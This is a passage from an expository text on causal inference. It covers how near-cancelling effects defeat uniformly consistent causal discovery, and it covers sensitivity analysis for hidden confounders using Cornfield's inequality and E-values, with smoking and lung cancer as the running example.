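In the linear example from Robins and colleagues, smoking has an effect of b on disease, and an unmeasured confounder has effects of a on smoking and c on disease. The correlation between smoking and disease is b + ac. With a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, the confounder contributes −0.72, which exactly cancels an effect of 0.72. If the effect is 0.73 instead, the correlation is 0.01. This population is faithful to its graph, even though the correlation is close to zero and smoking is slightly more harmful than in the first case.

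When the true correlation is small, an estimate from n people has a standard error of about 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of ρ at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator needs about (2.8/ρ)² people. For a correlation of 0.01, that is about 78,000. With 1,000 people, the chance of detecting it is about 6%, compared with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the correlation were zero. About 94% of studies that size would find no significant association, and investigators who assumed faithfulness would conclude that smoking is harmless.

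Moving b closer to 0.72 makes the required sample much larger but barely changes the harm:

| Effect of smoking (b) | Correlation (b + ac) | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.1 | about 780 |
| 0.73 | 0.01 | about 78,000 |
| 0.721 | 0.001 | about 7.8 million |
| 0.7201 | 0.0001 | about 780 million |

Even with a sample large enough to detect the association, these investigators would not learn that smoking is dangerous, because their procedure would only return "no conclusion".

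### Pointwise and uniform consistency

A procedure of this kind can answer "effect", "no effect" or "no conclusion", and only the first two answers can be wrong. Robins and colleagues set aside procedures that never reach a definite answer, and distinguish two standards for the rest:

- A procedure is pointwise consistent if, in each faithful population taken on its own, the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero as the sample grows.
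- A procedure is uniformly consistent if the highest probability of a wrong answer in any faithful population approaches zero as the sample grows.

No procedure can detect arbitrarily small effects, so the uniform standard has a tolerance, δ. Writing θ for the size of the effect, it requires that as the sample grows, for every δ > 0:

max P("effect") → 0 over populations with θ = 0

max P("no effect") → 0 over populations with |θ| ≥ δ

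Investigators using a uniformly consistent procedure can work out before a study how many people they need to keep the risk of error below 5%, whatever the population is like. If the procedure is only pointwise consistent, that number depends on a, b and c, which they don't know.

Robins and colleagues proved that uniformly consistent tests for an effect of smoking exist if the investigators record the confounder. If they don't record it, pointwise consistent tests exist only under faithfulness, and even then no test is uniformly consistent.

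The idea of the proof is that for every sample size, there are two populations that the data can't distinguish. Smoking is harmless and independent of disease in one, and has a large effect that the confounder almost cancels in the other. For a sample of 10,000, the second population could have b = 0.721 and a correlation of 0.001. The probability of any given result then differs between the two populations by at most 5 percentage points. Every procedure relies only on the data, so one that returns "no effect" 95% of the time when smoking is harmless must also return it at least 90% of the time when the effect is 0.721. The same is true for a sample of a million when b = 0.7201.

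The same reasoning rules out useful confidence intervals for the effect. In linear models with normally distributed variables, recording more variables doesn't help either if others may still be hidden.

If investigators don't know the order of events, uniform consistency fails even without hidden confounders. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, analyse a graph with the same shape as the third run of FCI, in which two unrelated causes affect smoking and smoking affects cancer. Suppose each cause has an effect of 0.05 on smoking, and smoking has an effect of 0.4 on cancer. In a rival model, cancer affects smoking with an effect of about 0.398, and each cause has an effect of 0.021 on cancer and about 0.042 on smoking. Both models give the same correlations, except that each cause has a correlation of 0.020 with cancer in the first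 model and 0.021 in the second. A single test would need more than six million people to detect the difference.

Randomisation avoids the problem, because the association then measures the effect itself. With b = 0.73, fewer than 30 people would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, whereas detecting the observed correlation would take 78,000. Recording every confounder is not quite as good. Robins and colleagues point out that if the confounders are continuous or take very many values, few people in the sample will share them, so investigators need further assumptions about how smoothly the risks vary.

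### How likely is a world without hidden common causes?

A Bayesian can object that this is a worst-case analysis. As the sample grows, b + ac must be closer to zero for a near-cancellation to go unnoticed, which becomes less and less probable under a fixed, smooth prior distribution. Robins and colleagues agree that with such a prior, the evidence will eventually favour "no effect" when smoking and disease are independent, but only if the prior also gives a reasonable probability to there being no confounder.

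Suppose a study of 10,000 people finds a correlation within 0.02 of zero. If there is no confounder and no effect, this happens about 95% of the time. If there is a confounder, and we assume the true correlation is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, it happens about 2% of the time. An investigator who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now favour no confounder and no effect by nearly 50 to 1. But if the initial odds were 1,000 to 1 on a confounder, the investigator should still favour a confounder by about 20 to 1, and if there is one, the effect of smoking could be large or small.

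Robins and Wasserman, in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge*, argue that the second investigator's view is closer to what epidemiologists, economists and social scientists believe. The world contains so many potential common causes that it would be surprising if none affected both variables. They prove that if the probability of "no unmeasured common causes" is small relative to the sample size, the data alone cannot identify causal relationships, even under faithfulness. They conclude that observational studies can never reliably rule small effects in or out, and that even a fairly large association doesn't establish causation without knowledge of the subject.

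The premise is plausible, but it only says that a common cause exists, not how strong it is. Confounders can only hide an effect about as large as their combined contribution to the correlation. A hundred very weak common causes would make "no unmeasured common causes" false without hiding an effect of 0.72. So the argument is strongest for small effects. For large ones, the investigator needs some reason to think the total confounding is small, which is the kind of background knowledge Robins and Wasserman ask for.

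Wasserman goes further in the lecture notes *Causal Inference*, under the heading "Causal Discovery Is Impossible". He argues that any observational study has to allow for hidden confounders, that causal effects are functions of those confounders, and that nobody can estimate a function of unobserved variables. The only valid confidence interval for such an effect, he says, is the entire real line. He also objects to inferring from three variables, by reasoning much like FCI's, that there are no confounders "in the Universe". The inference concerns only confounders of those variables, but it does require that no gene, habit or circumstance anywhere affects both the cause and its effect.

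Investigators can estimate an effect that depends on unobserved variables when the design of the study, or knowledge of the mechanism, relates it to recorded variables. In a randomised trial, the average effect also depends on how the treatment interacts with hidden variables, but investigators can estimate it without recording any of them. The front-door formula allows the same without an experiment, if its assumptions about tar are true. The claim that nobody can estimate a function of unobserved variables is therefore too strong, but Wasserman's conclusion is justified for procedures that rely only on the Markov and faithfulness assumptions and need a guarantee for finite samples.

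### Strong faithfulness and how often it fails

One reply is to strengthen faithfulness so that it also excludes near-cancellations. For normally distributed variables, Zhang and Spirtes define λ-strong-faithfulness, where λ is a small positive number. Whenever the graph doesn't d-separate two variables given some set of others, their partial correlation given that set must exceed λ in absolute value. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary faithfulness.

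Every partial correlation is then either exactly zero or larger than λ, so investigators know how large a sample they need to tell the two apart. Zhang and Spirtes prove that the standard search algorithms are uniformly consistent under this assumption, for any fixed λ above zero. The result covers FCI, which allows for hidden confounders. They also show that, given a smooth prior distribution, choosing a small enough λ makes violations arbitrarily improbable. But a smaller λ requires a larger sample, and with λ = 0.001 a single test needs millions of people.

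In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler and colleagues calculated how often the assumption fails in linear models with independent noise of variance 1 and causal coefficients each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In the space of possible coefficients, near-cancellations fill a layer around each surface of exact cancellations. Larger graphs have more of these surfaces, often with more complicated curves, and the layers take up more of the space.

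They derived lower bounds on the share of models that violate λ-strong-faithfulness, for three shapes of graph with p variables:

- In a tree, every variable except the first has exactly one direct cause. The share is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1).
- In a ring, the arrows form a single closed loop if one ignores their directions. The exponent is p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2.
- With parallel routes, one variable affects another through p − 2 separate intermediates. The exponent is (p − 2)(2^(p−3) + 1).

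These formulas give the following minimum shares:

| Graph | 10 variables, λ = 0.01 | 10 variables, λ = 0.1 | 50 variables, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9% | 61% | 39% |
| Ring | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Parallel routes | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In a tree, only one route connects any two variables, so effects cannot cancel. Violations in a tree come from weak arrows, and missing one causes only a small error in the estimated size of an effect. In the other two graphs, effects along separate routes can nearly cancel, so an investigator can miss large effects.

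The PC algorithm, a relative of FCI that assumes causal sufficiency, uses only some of the possible tests, so it doesn't need every dependence to be strong. For a ring of 10 variables with λ = 0.01, the weaker condition that PC needs fails in at least 25% of models, compared with 37% for the full condition. With parallel routes, the bound is the same for both conditions.

Real causal strengths may not be uniformly distributed. But the usual argument against exact cancellation also assumes a smooth distribution of strengths, so anyone who relies on it has to accept what such distributions imply about near-cancellation.

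Uhler and colleagues also note that the problem disappears in their three-variable example if the investigator knows the time order of the variables and there are no hidden confounders. Knowing that the pill comes before pregnancy, and pregnancy before thrombosis, the investigator can regress thrombosis on the other two and see the pill's direct effect, even though the overall correlation between the pill and thrombosis is zero.

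### A simulation with 50 variables

In *An empirical study of one of the simplest causal prediction algorithms*, Mooij and Cremers (2015) tested how much near-violations matter in practice. Their algorithm looks for groups of four variables with the pattern from the third run of FCI, in which two unrelated causes affect X and are independent of Y given X. It then predicts that setting X will affect Y as their observed association suggests. Under faithfulness, this prediction is correct even when there may be hidden confounders.

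They generated random linear systems in which each variable had up to three direct causes, and drew 3,000 observations from each. The algorithm considered only four variables at a time, so the others were in effect hidden. They then compared its predictions with simulated interventions, and with the predictions of someone who assumed that interventions never change anything:

| | 10 variables | 50 variables |
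|---|---|---|
| Share of the algorithm's causal claims that were true | 93% | 51% |
| Share expected from random guessing | 23% | 9% |
| Average prediction error of the algorithm | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Average error when assuming no effects | 1.07 | 0.85 |

With 50 variables, the algorithm still found causes far more often than chance, but its predictions were worse than predictions that assumed nothing causes anything. Its average error was 0.25 when it had found a real causal relation of the right kind and 1.03 when it was mistaken about the pattern. The individual independence tests were mostly accurate, but their errors tended to occur together.

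Mooij and Cremers got similar results when they made all the causal strengths positive, and they infer that cancelling paths are not necessarily the reason. Positive strengths prevent cancellation in the overall correlations, but not once a common effect is held fixed, since this can create a negative association that offsets a positive effect, as in the cough example. Near-cancellation might therefore still explain part of the result, along with dependences that are weak because they pass through long chains.

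### Which violations investigators can detect

Some violations of faithfulness leave a contradiction in the data. Suppose the pill reduces pregnancy, with an effect of −0.6, and raises the level of a clotting factor, with an effect of 0.6. Pregnancy and the clotting factor each raise the risk of thrombosis, with an effect of 0.5, and the pill has no other effect on thrombosis. The two routes contribute −0.3 and 0.3, so the pill and thrombosis are independent overall. They are also independent given both pregnancy and the clotting factor, because holding these fixed blocks both routes.

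PC and FCI stop searching once they find a set that separates two variables. They find that the pill and thrombosis are independent with nothing held fixed, and infer that pregnancy is a collider between them. This puts an arrowhead at the pregnancy end of the edge between pregnancy and thrombosis. They also find that pregnancy and the clotting factor are independent given the pill, and correctly infer that thrombosis is a collider between those two, which puts an arrowhead at the thrombosis end of the same edge. An ordinary causal graph can't contain an edge with arrowheads at both ends, so PC's output isn't a valid one. FCI's output would wrongly show a hidden common cause in place of the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis.

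A modified algorithm, conservative PC, checks more sets before deciding. If X and Z each share an edge with Y but not with each other, it looks at the sets that separate X from Z:

1. If none of them contains Y, it marks Y as a collider.
2. If all of them contain Y, it marks Y as a non-collider.
3. If some contain Y and others don't, it marks the triple as ambiguous.

In this example, the pill and thrombosis are independent given one set that excludes pregnancy and given another that includes it, so the algorithm marks the triple of pill, pregnancy and thrombosis as ambiguous. It does the same for the triple with the clotting factor in place of pregnancy. It still finds that thrombosis is a collider between pregnancy and the clotting factor, so neither of those can be a collider in its own triple. The investigator can therefore resolve both ambiguities and conclude that pregnancy and the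 clotting factor cause thrombosis.

Spirtes and Zhang (2014) explain in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* that, for this to work, Conservative PC needs adjacency-faithfulness, which means that two variables joined by an arrow are dependent no matter which others are held fixed. If this holds, any mistake about colliders must come from a kind of contradiction that the algorithm checks for.

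Adjacency-faithfulness can be weakened to triangle-faithfulness, which applies only to three variables X, Y and Z with an arrow between every pair. If Y is not a collider between X and Z, then X and Z must be dependent given every set that leaves out Y. If Y is a collider, they must be dependent given every set that includes Y. Under the Markov, minimality and triangle-faithfulness assumptions, every violation of faithfulness is detectable in principle.

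This assumption excludes the most troublesome cases so far, in which arrows join all three variables: the original pill example, the confounder that hides the harm of smoking, and the cough.

To deal with near-cancellations, Spirtes and Zhang propose the k-triangle-faithfulness assumption for linear models with Gaussian noise. When triangle-faithfulness requires X and Z to be dependent, their partial correlation must be at least k times the strength of the arrow between them. If k = 0.1 and the pill has a direct effect of 0.31 on thrombosis, the correlation between them must be at least 0.031, so a correlation of 0.01 would violate the assumption. The assumption still allows an arrow with a strength of 0.001, which strong faithfulness would exclude.

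With this assumption, Spirtes and Zhang obtain a uniformly consistent estimator of causal strengths. The estimator may miss arrows, but in large samples the missing ones are weak. It needs more tests than PC, and many of them hold more variables fixed, which makes them less likely to detect a dependence. Spirtes and Zhang say it isn't clear whether their assumption is much more likely to hold than strong faithfulness. The method also assumes no common cause is hidden, so it can't help investigators who have recorded only smoking and disease.

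### A limit on false discoveries

Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, limit how many of an algorithm's claims are false instead of trying to recover the whole graph. They start from a weakness that conservative PC shares with PC. When testing a pair of variables, both algorithms hold fixed only variables that still share an edge with one of the pair. If a cancellation has already removed the wrong edge, they may never test the set that would separate some other pair, and a false edge between that pair remains.

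The m-conservative PC algorithm first draws an undirected graph, which joins two variables if they are dependent given all the others. It then tests whether each pair is independent given each set of variables that lie within m steps of one of the pair in this graph. Like conservative PC, it marks contradictions as ambiguous, and it includes further checks for errors in the tests.

An arrow between two variables is missing from the undirected graph only when its effect exactly offsets the association created by holding their common effects fixed. Jahn and colleagues assume m-connected-collider faithfulness, which requires that in every group of at least m arrows that spread out from a single variable, at least one arrow is not cancelled in this way. With m = 1, no arrow can be cancelled, but even this assumption is weaker than triangle-faithfulness. A larger m weakens the assumption further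 but requires many more tests.

Let Δ be the largest number of arrows that meet at any variable, α the significance level, and p the probability that the undirected graph is missing an edge. Jahn and colleagues prove that the expected share of false discoveries is at most

(Δ + 1)α + p

With Δ = 4, α = 0.01 and p = 0.02, the limit is 7%. It holds in finite samples if the tests have valid p-values.

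The algorithm's output usually represents several possible graphs, and the guarantee bounds false discoveries only for the graph that has the fewest. In an experiment with 10,000 observations from a light tunnel, a physical apparatus with a known causal graph, the algorithm marked many triples as ambiguous. Jahn and colleagues recommend treating such results as a guide to further experiments.

Their definition of a false discovery also leaves out some false causal claims. A graph contains a false discovery only if it entails a dependence that the true graph doesn't. The original pill example satisfies their assumption with m = 1, because the pill and thrombosis are dependent when pregnancy is held fixed. With perfect tests, the algorithm would return pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis, which wrongly makes thrombosis a cause of pregnancy. This error doesn't count as a false discovery, because the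 true graph entails no independences, so no other graph can entail a dependence that it lacks.

Jahn and colleagues assume linear relations, Gaussian noise and causal sufficiency (no unmeasured common causes). Their bound therefore doesn't limit the chance of a false arrow between smoking and cancer if an unmeasured gene causes both.

### Benchmarks that break the assumptions

In the linear systems that Yi and colleagues simulated, with ten variables and 2,000 observations each, hidden confounders added more errors than cancellation for eight of the nine methods. The table gives the average number of errors for four of them:

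| Method | No violation | Hidden confounders | Cancellation | Standardised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 12.4 | 18.1 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| GES | 13.8 | 25.9 | 17.8 | 13.8 |
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 18.0 |
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 17.9 |

GES looks for the graph with the best statistical score, while NOTEARS and DAGMA adjust the strengths of all the arrows at once. All four methods assume no hidden confounders, but only PC and GES assume faithfulness. Unsurprisingly, cancellation did little harm to NOTEARS and DAGMA. Even for PC and GES, hidden confounders added three to four times as many errors as cancellation did.

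Yi and colleagues also scored the graphs by how well they predict the results of interventions (lower is better). PC scored 40.9 with no violation, 40.6 with cancellation and 58.1 with hidden confounders.

The low error counts for NOTEARS and DAGMA are partly an artefact of the simulations. In the simulated systems, variables further along a causal chain tend to vary more, so a method can infer the direction of the arrows from the variances. When Yi and colleagues rescaled every variable to have the same variance, both methods did worse than PC. Real variables come in arbitrary units, so the original error counts are a poor guide to how these methods would do in practice. Yi and colleagues also chose the best settings for each method on each data set, which requires knowing the true graph.

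The cancellations in these tests were exact. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for data recorded over time, also weakens causal effects until they are close to zero, which makes them hard to detect even when nothing cancels them. It simulates hidden confounders that act on several variables at once or after a delay, and varies their influence.

On the evidence from Yi and colleagues, hidden confounding is usually the more damaging problem for methods that ignore it.

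## How strong a hidden confounder must be to explain an association

Investigators use search algorithms such as FCI to try to find out whether a hidden confounder exists. In sensitivity analysis, they allow that one may exist and calculate how strong it would have to be to produce the whole observed association. They can then judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible. The calculation is ordinary algebra about averages, so it doesn't assume faithfulness and holds even in populations where effects cancel or nearly cancel.

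### Cornfield's inequality

In 1959, some scientists still thought that an inherited trait might explain why smokers got more lung cancer. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, worked out what such a trait would have to be like. Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, reprints their proof, which concerns a harmless exposure and a confounder that each person either has or lacks. For the gene story, let p1 be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p0 the share of non-smokers who do. Let r1 be the risk of cancer among carriers and r0 the risk among non-carriers. The gene is more common among smokers and raises the risk, so p1 > p0 and r1 > r0. The observed risk ratio is then

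RR = [p1 r1 + (1 − p1) r0] / [p0 r1 + (1 − p0) r0]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator, dividing by p0 r1 and rearranging gives

p1/p0 = RR + [r0 / (p0 r1)] × [(1 − p0) RR − (1 − p1)]

The last bracket is positive, because RR is greater than 1 and 1 − p0 is greater than 1 − p1. So the gene must be at least RR times as common among smokers as among non-smokers (p1/p0 ≥ RR). p1/p0 equals RR only if r0 = 0, meaning that nobody without the gene gets cancer. Any cancers among non-carriers bring the risk ratio closer to 1, so p1/p0 must be larger than RR to produce the observed association.

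Cornfield and colleagues applied this to a risk ratio of nine for cigarette smokers and an imaginary "hormone X". If smoking is harmless and the hormone explains the association, the hormone must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers produce it, at least 45% of smokers must. The hormone can't explain the association if more than about 11% of non-smokers produce it, because more than 100% of smokers would then have to produce it.

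The confounder must also have a large effect on the disease. The risks for smokers and non-smokers are both weighted averages of r1 and r0, so the smokers' risk can't exceed r1 and the non-smokers' risk can't be below r0. Therefore r1/r0 is also at least RR. Cornfield and colleagues concluded that any such trait would have to be linked to lung cancer at least as strongly as cigarettes are, and that nobody had found or suggested one.

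The statistician Paul Rosenbaum, whom Schield quotes, regarded the inequality as an important conceptual advance. It gives a specific figure for each observational study, whereas the warning that association does not imply causation applies equally to all of them.

Cornfield and colleagues thought that a similar calculation with risk differences led to no useful conclusion. Schield disagrees. If smoking is harmless, then

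R1 − R0 = (r1 − r0) × (p1 − p0)

where R1 and R0 are the risks among smokers and non-smokers. Since neither factor on the right can exceed 1, each must be at least as large as the observed difference. This is easier to teach than the ratio version, but it is a weak requirement when the disease is rare. In the invented population of 10,000, it requires the gene to be only 4.8 percentage points more common among smokers, whereas the ratio version requires it to be 3.6 times as common.

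### Combining the two strengths

A confounder may satisfy both of these conditions and still be too weak to explain the association. A sharper bound considers the two strengths together. Write RR1 for p1/p0 and RR2 for r1/r0. Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by r0 gives

RR = [1 + (RR2 − 1) p1] / [1 + (RR2 − 1) p1/RR1]

For fixed RR1 and RR2, this increases with p1, so it is largest when every smoker carries the gene. Setting p1 = 1 gives

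RR ≤ RR1 × RR2 / (RR1 + RR2 − 1)

This derivation covers only a single yes-or-no confounder. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that the same bound holds for any number of confounders with any number of levels, even if their effects differ between smokers and non-smokers. In this general version, RR1 is the largest factor by which any level of the confounder is more common among the exposed than among the unexposed. For RR2, the disease risk at the highest-risk level of the confounder is divided by the risk at the lowest-risk level, separately for the exposed and the unexposed. RR2 is the larger of these two ratios.

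If smoking has an effect, dividing the observed risk ratio by the bound gives the smallest value the true ratio could have. Cornfield's two conditions are limiting cases. The bound approaches RR1 as RR2 becomes very large, and it approaches RR2 as RR1 becomes very large.

The gene in the invented population is 6.5 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and makes cancer 10 times as likely. The bound is therefore 6.5 × 10 / (6.5 + 10 − 1), or about 4.2. The observed ratio is lower, at 3.6, because only 63% of smokers, rather than all of them, carry the gene.

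Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge that the title of their paper, "Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions", needs some qualification. They make no assumptions about the confounder when they calculate which strengths could explain an association, but an investigator who says that the real confounder has strengths of 2 and 3 is making one.

### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed summarising the bound in one number, the E-value. This is the smallest risk ratio that a confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the disease, beyond any measured variables, to explain the whole association. To find it, set RR1 and RR2 equal to E, and the bound equal to the observed ratio:

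E² / (2E − 1) = RR

E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0

The quadratic has two solutions, but the smaller is never above 1, so it isn't the one we need. The larger is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the invented population, E is 3.6 + 3.0 = 6.6. The gene's association with smoking is slightly lower, at 6.5, but its larger effect on cancer compensates. The calculation gives the required strength but doesn't show whether such a gene exists, so an epidemiologist who dismissed any confounder that strong as implausible would be wrong here.

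A confounder may be too weak to explain an association even if one of its two ratios exceeds the E-value. Ding and VanderWeele give the example of an observed ratio of 3, for which the E-value is 5.45. A confounder with ratios of 5.5 and 3.1 satisfies both of Cornfield's conditions, because both ratios are above 3. But the joint bound is 5.5 × 3.1 / (5.5 + 3.1 − 1) = 2.24, which is below 3, so this confounder can't fully explain the association.

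The same algebra applies to a confounder that hides a real effect, and *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* gives bounds in both directions. Suppose smoking doubles the risk of a disease, but the observed risk is the same in smokers and non-smokers. The hidden confounder must then have a bound of at least 2, which requires ratios of at least about 3.4 if they are equal. Investigators who find no association can say how strong a confounder must be to hide a doubling of the risk, whereas the search algorithms would have to assume that no such cancellation occurs.

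### What a risk ratio of ten rules out

Ding and VanderWeele apply the method to a study by Hammond and Horn, who followed 187,783 men for 44 months. Cigarette smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.02 to 14.36. For a confounder that is equally strongly associated with smoking and with cancer, the smallest possible true risk ratios are:

| Strength of each association | Smallest true risk ratio for smoking |
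|---|---|
| 2 | 8.05 |
| 3 | 5.96 |
| 5 | 3.86 |
| 10 | 2.04 |
| 10.73 | 1.91 |
| 20.95 | 1 |

The E-value is 20.95, almost twice the strength that Cornfield's conditions require. For the lower end of the confidence interval, it is still 15.52. The gene from the invented population would be far too weak to explain the association, because the true ratio would still be at least 2.6 after dividing 10.73 by the gene's bound of 4.2.

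A confounder with both ratios equal to 20.95 would explain the whole association only if every smoker had it. If half of smokers had it, both ratios would have to be about 31. So a confounder of ordinary strength couldn't be the whole explanation, but it could still exaggerate the effect. If both ratios were 3, for instance, the true risk ratio could be as low as 6.

Weaker associations are more vulnerable. VanderWeele and Ding calculate E-values for three studies of breastfeeding:

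| Association | Ratio (95% interval) | E-value for the estimate | E-value for the limit nearest 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula feeding and infant death from respiratory infection | 3.9 (1.8–8.7) | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Breastfeeding and ovarian cancer in the mother | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia | 0.80 (0.71–0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

For ratios below 1, the formula uses the inverse of the ratio. The leukaemia result has a smaller p-value than the ovarian cancer result, so chance is a less likely explanation for it, but a much weaker confounder could explain it. A bigger sample would not fix this, because the E-value for the estimate depends on the size of the association.

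The respiratory study didn't adjust for the mother's smoking. If smoking were twice as common among mothers who used formula, and multiplied the infant's risk of death by four, the bound would be 1.6 and the true ratio would still be at least 2.4.

Research on air pollution often involves much smaller ratios. In *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026), mortality is 1.089 times as high at a pollution level of 9 micrograms per cubic metre as at 5, and the E-value is 1.40. A fairly modest confounder could account for the difference, but this is not evidence that one does. The epidemiologist J. P. Vandenbroucke, whom Schield quotes in a later collection of writings on Cornfield, complains that people have used the 1959 argument in reverse to dismiss any risk ratio below 3. A small ratio has more possible explanations than a large one, so it needs more support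 from other studies and from biology, but Cornfield's inequality is not a reason to reject it.

### Several confounders acting together

Many critics of the E-value have focused on cases with more than one confounder. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) argued in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* that the measure is prone to misinterpretation. According to Sjölander and Greenland (2022) in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, Ioannidis and colleagues were concerned that dozens of modest confounders could together have a very large effect.

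Several weak confounders could together explain a strong association. Suppose several independent traits are each twice as common among smokers, each doubles the risk of cancer, and their effects multiply. One such trait can produce a risk ratio of at most 1.33, but nine can produce up to 1.33⁹, or about 13, even though each trait's risk ratios of 2 with smoking and cancer are far below the E-value of 20.95. For nine to explain the observed ratio of 10.73, each would have to be present in at least 86% of smokers. If half of smokers and a quarter of non-smokers had each trait, it would take fourteen.

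This is consistent with Ding and VanderWeele's theorem, which treats the nine traits as one confounder with many levels. The combination of all nine is 2⁹ = 512 times as common among smokers, and people with all nine have 512 times the risk of people with none. Those two ratios give a bound of about 256, but the traits produce a ratio of at most 13. With multiple confounders, the strengths in the formula can be very large even when the bias is fairly small.

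Sjölander and Greenland found the same thing using records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They looked at whether patients who took anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis. They had data on 14 possible confounders and, for the exercise, assumed there were no others. Adjusting for all 14 gave a risk ratio of 1.15, which they treated as the true value. They then pretended that some or all of the 14 were unmeasured.

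Without adjustment, the ratio was 1.24, so confounding accounted for only 7% of it. The E-value was 1.79, but the 14 confounders together had strengths of 9.93 and 261, which are far higher. With these strengths, the formula gives a lower limit of 0.13 for the true ratio, which is too low to be useful. After adjustment for the five most influential confounders, the bias was below 1%, but the lower limit was still 0.70. It rose above 1 only after adjustment for 11 of the 14.

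The strengths are so large because they come from comparing the most extreme combinations of confounders, which very few patients have. Sjölander and Greenland conclude that a high E-value can be falsely reassuring, because the combined strengths may be higher still, and that a low one can be falsely alarming, because the actual bias may be slight. They expect the same problem in genetics, where thousands of variants might each have a tiny effect while a few very rare combinations have extreme effects.

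For smoking, an E-value of about 21 is strong evidence that a single gene doesn't explain the whole association, since few single genes could plausibly have effects that large. It is weaker evidence against a combination of many variants. To assess that explanation, investigators would need to know how the variants are distributed among smokers and non-smokers.

VanderWeele and colleagues have replied to this problem in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) and elsewhere. One proposal, which Sjölander and Greenland discuss, is to imagine grouping the confounders into a few broad categories, chosen so that adjusting for the categories would leave a bias of only about 3%. The relevant strengths would then be much smaller. Sjölander and Greenland accept the logic but doubt that researchers can guess the strengths of imaginary categories of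 variables they haven't measured. Their doubt seems right, although any method that requires guesses about unknown confounders has the same difficulty.

### Disagreements about using E-values

Ioannidis and colleagues also objected that the E-value contains no information beyond the risk ratio. They are right, and for ratios above 2 the E-value is very close to 0.5 less than twice the ratio. But a change of scale can still help readers. Someone who sees a risk ratio of 10.73 might suppose that a confounder with tenfold associations could explain it, and the E-value shows that it could not.

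A more serious worry is that researchers report the number without thinking about what the confounder might be. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, searched for papers that reported E-values up to the end of 2018. According to Sjölander and Greenland's summary, 87 papers contained 516 E-values, and for 348 of these the researchers considered confounding unlikely to affect the result. The E-values evidently had little to do with the researchers' conclusions, since the median was 1.82 in that group and 1.88 where researchers thought confounding was likely to matter.

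VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, recommend that researchers report E-values for both the estimate and its confidence interval, discuss which specific confounders might be missing, and compare the E-value with known associations. These can come from earlier studies of the missing confounder or from the variables the study measured. If income, age and education each have ratios below 1.5 in the same data, a missing confounder with ratios of 7 would be surprising.

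The comparison also depends on what the study has already adjusted for. VanderWeele and Ding describe two studies with an E-value of 2.5. One adjusts for education, income, occupation, home ownership and wealth, and the other only for whether someone went to college. The first is more robust, because the missing confounder would need ratios of 2.5 even after adjustment for all five measures. They refuse to set a cut-off for an acceptable E-value, citing the harm done by the conventional 0.05 cut-off for p-values.

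MacLehose and colleagues, quoted by Sjölander and Greenland, call it irresponsible to calculate E-values for known but unmeasured confounders, because the calculation ignores what investigators know about them. If earlier surveys show how common a suspected confounder is among smokers and non-smokers, it is clearly better to use the exact formula than the bound. Sjölander and Greenland still consider the E-value useful as a quick check on a single known candidate, because a large value may mean that further analysis is unnecessary.

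### Other sources of error

E-values deal only with confounding, so a large one doesn't rule out other sources of a spurious association. If doctors recognised 90% of lung cancers in smokers but only 60% in non-smokers, smoking would appear to raise the risk by half even if it were harmless and there were no confounder. A badly selected sample can also create an association, as with the basketball players, and so can running many analyses and publishing the most striking one.

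This kind of analysis works best for yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios, according to Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Many studies instead report odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios only when the disease is rare. For common outcomes, VanderWeele and Ding suggest using the square root of the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) avoids the approximation by deriving versions of Cornfield's inequalities and the joint bound directly for odds ratios.

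When an exposure changes over time, confounding can occur more than once. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the E-value to studies of such exposures and concludes that they may be more vulnerable to unmeasured confounding than the usual E-value suggests. As a rough illustration, if confounding at two times contributes equally to a risk ratio of 3.6, and the contributions multiply, each must account for a ratio of only 1.9. That requires confounder strengths of about 3.2 instead of 6.6.

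*Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) proposes an exact method as an alternative to the E-value bound. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) calculates the probability that confounding exceeds the threshold, as well as the threshold itself, to make the judgement of plausibility explicit.

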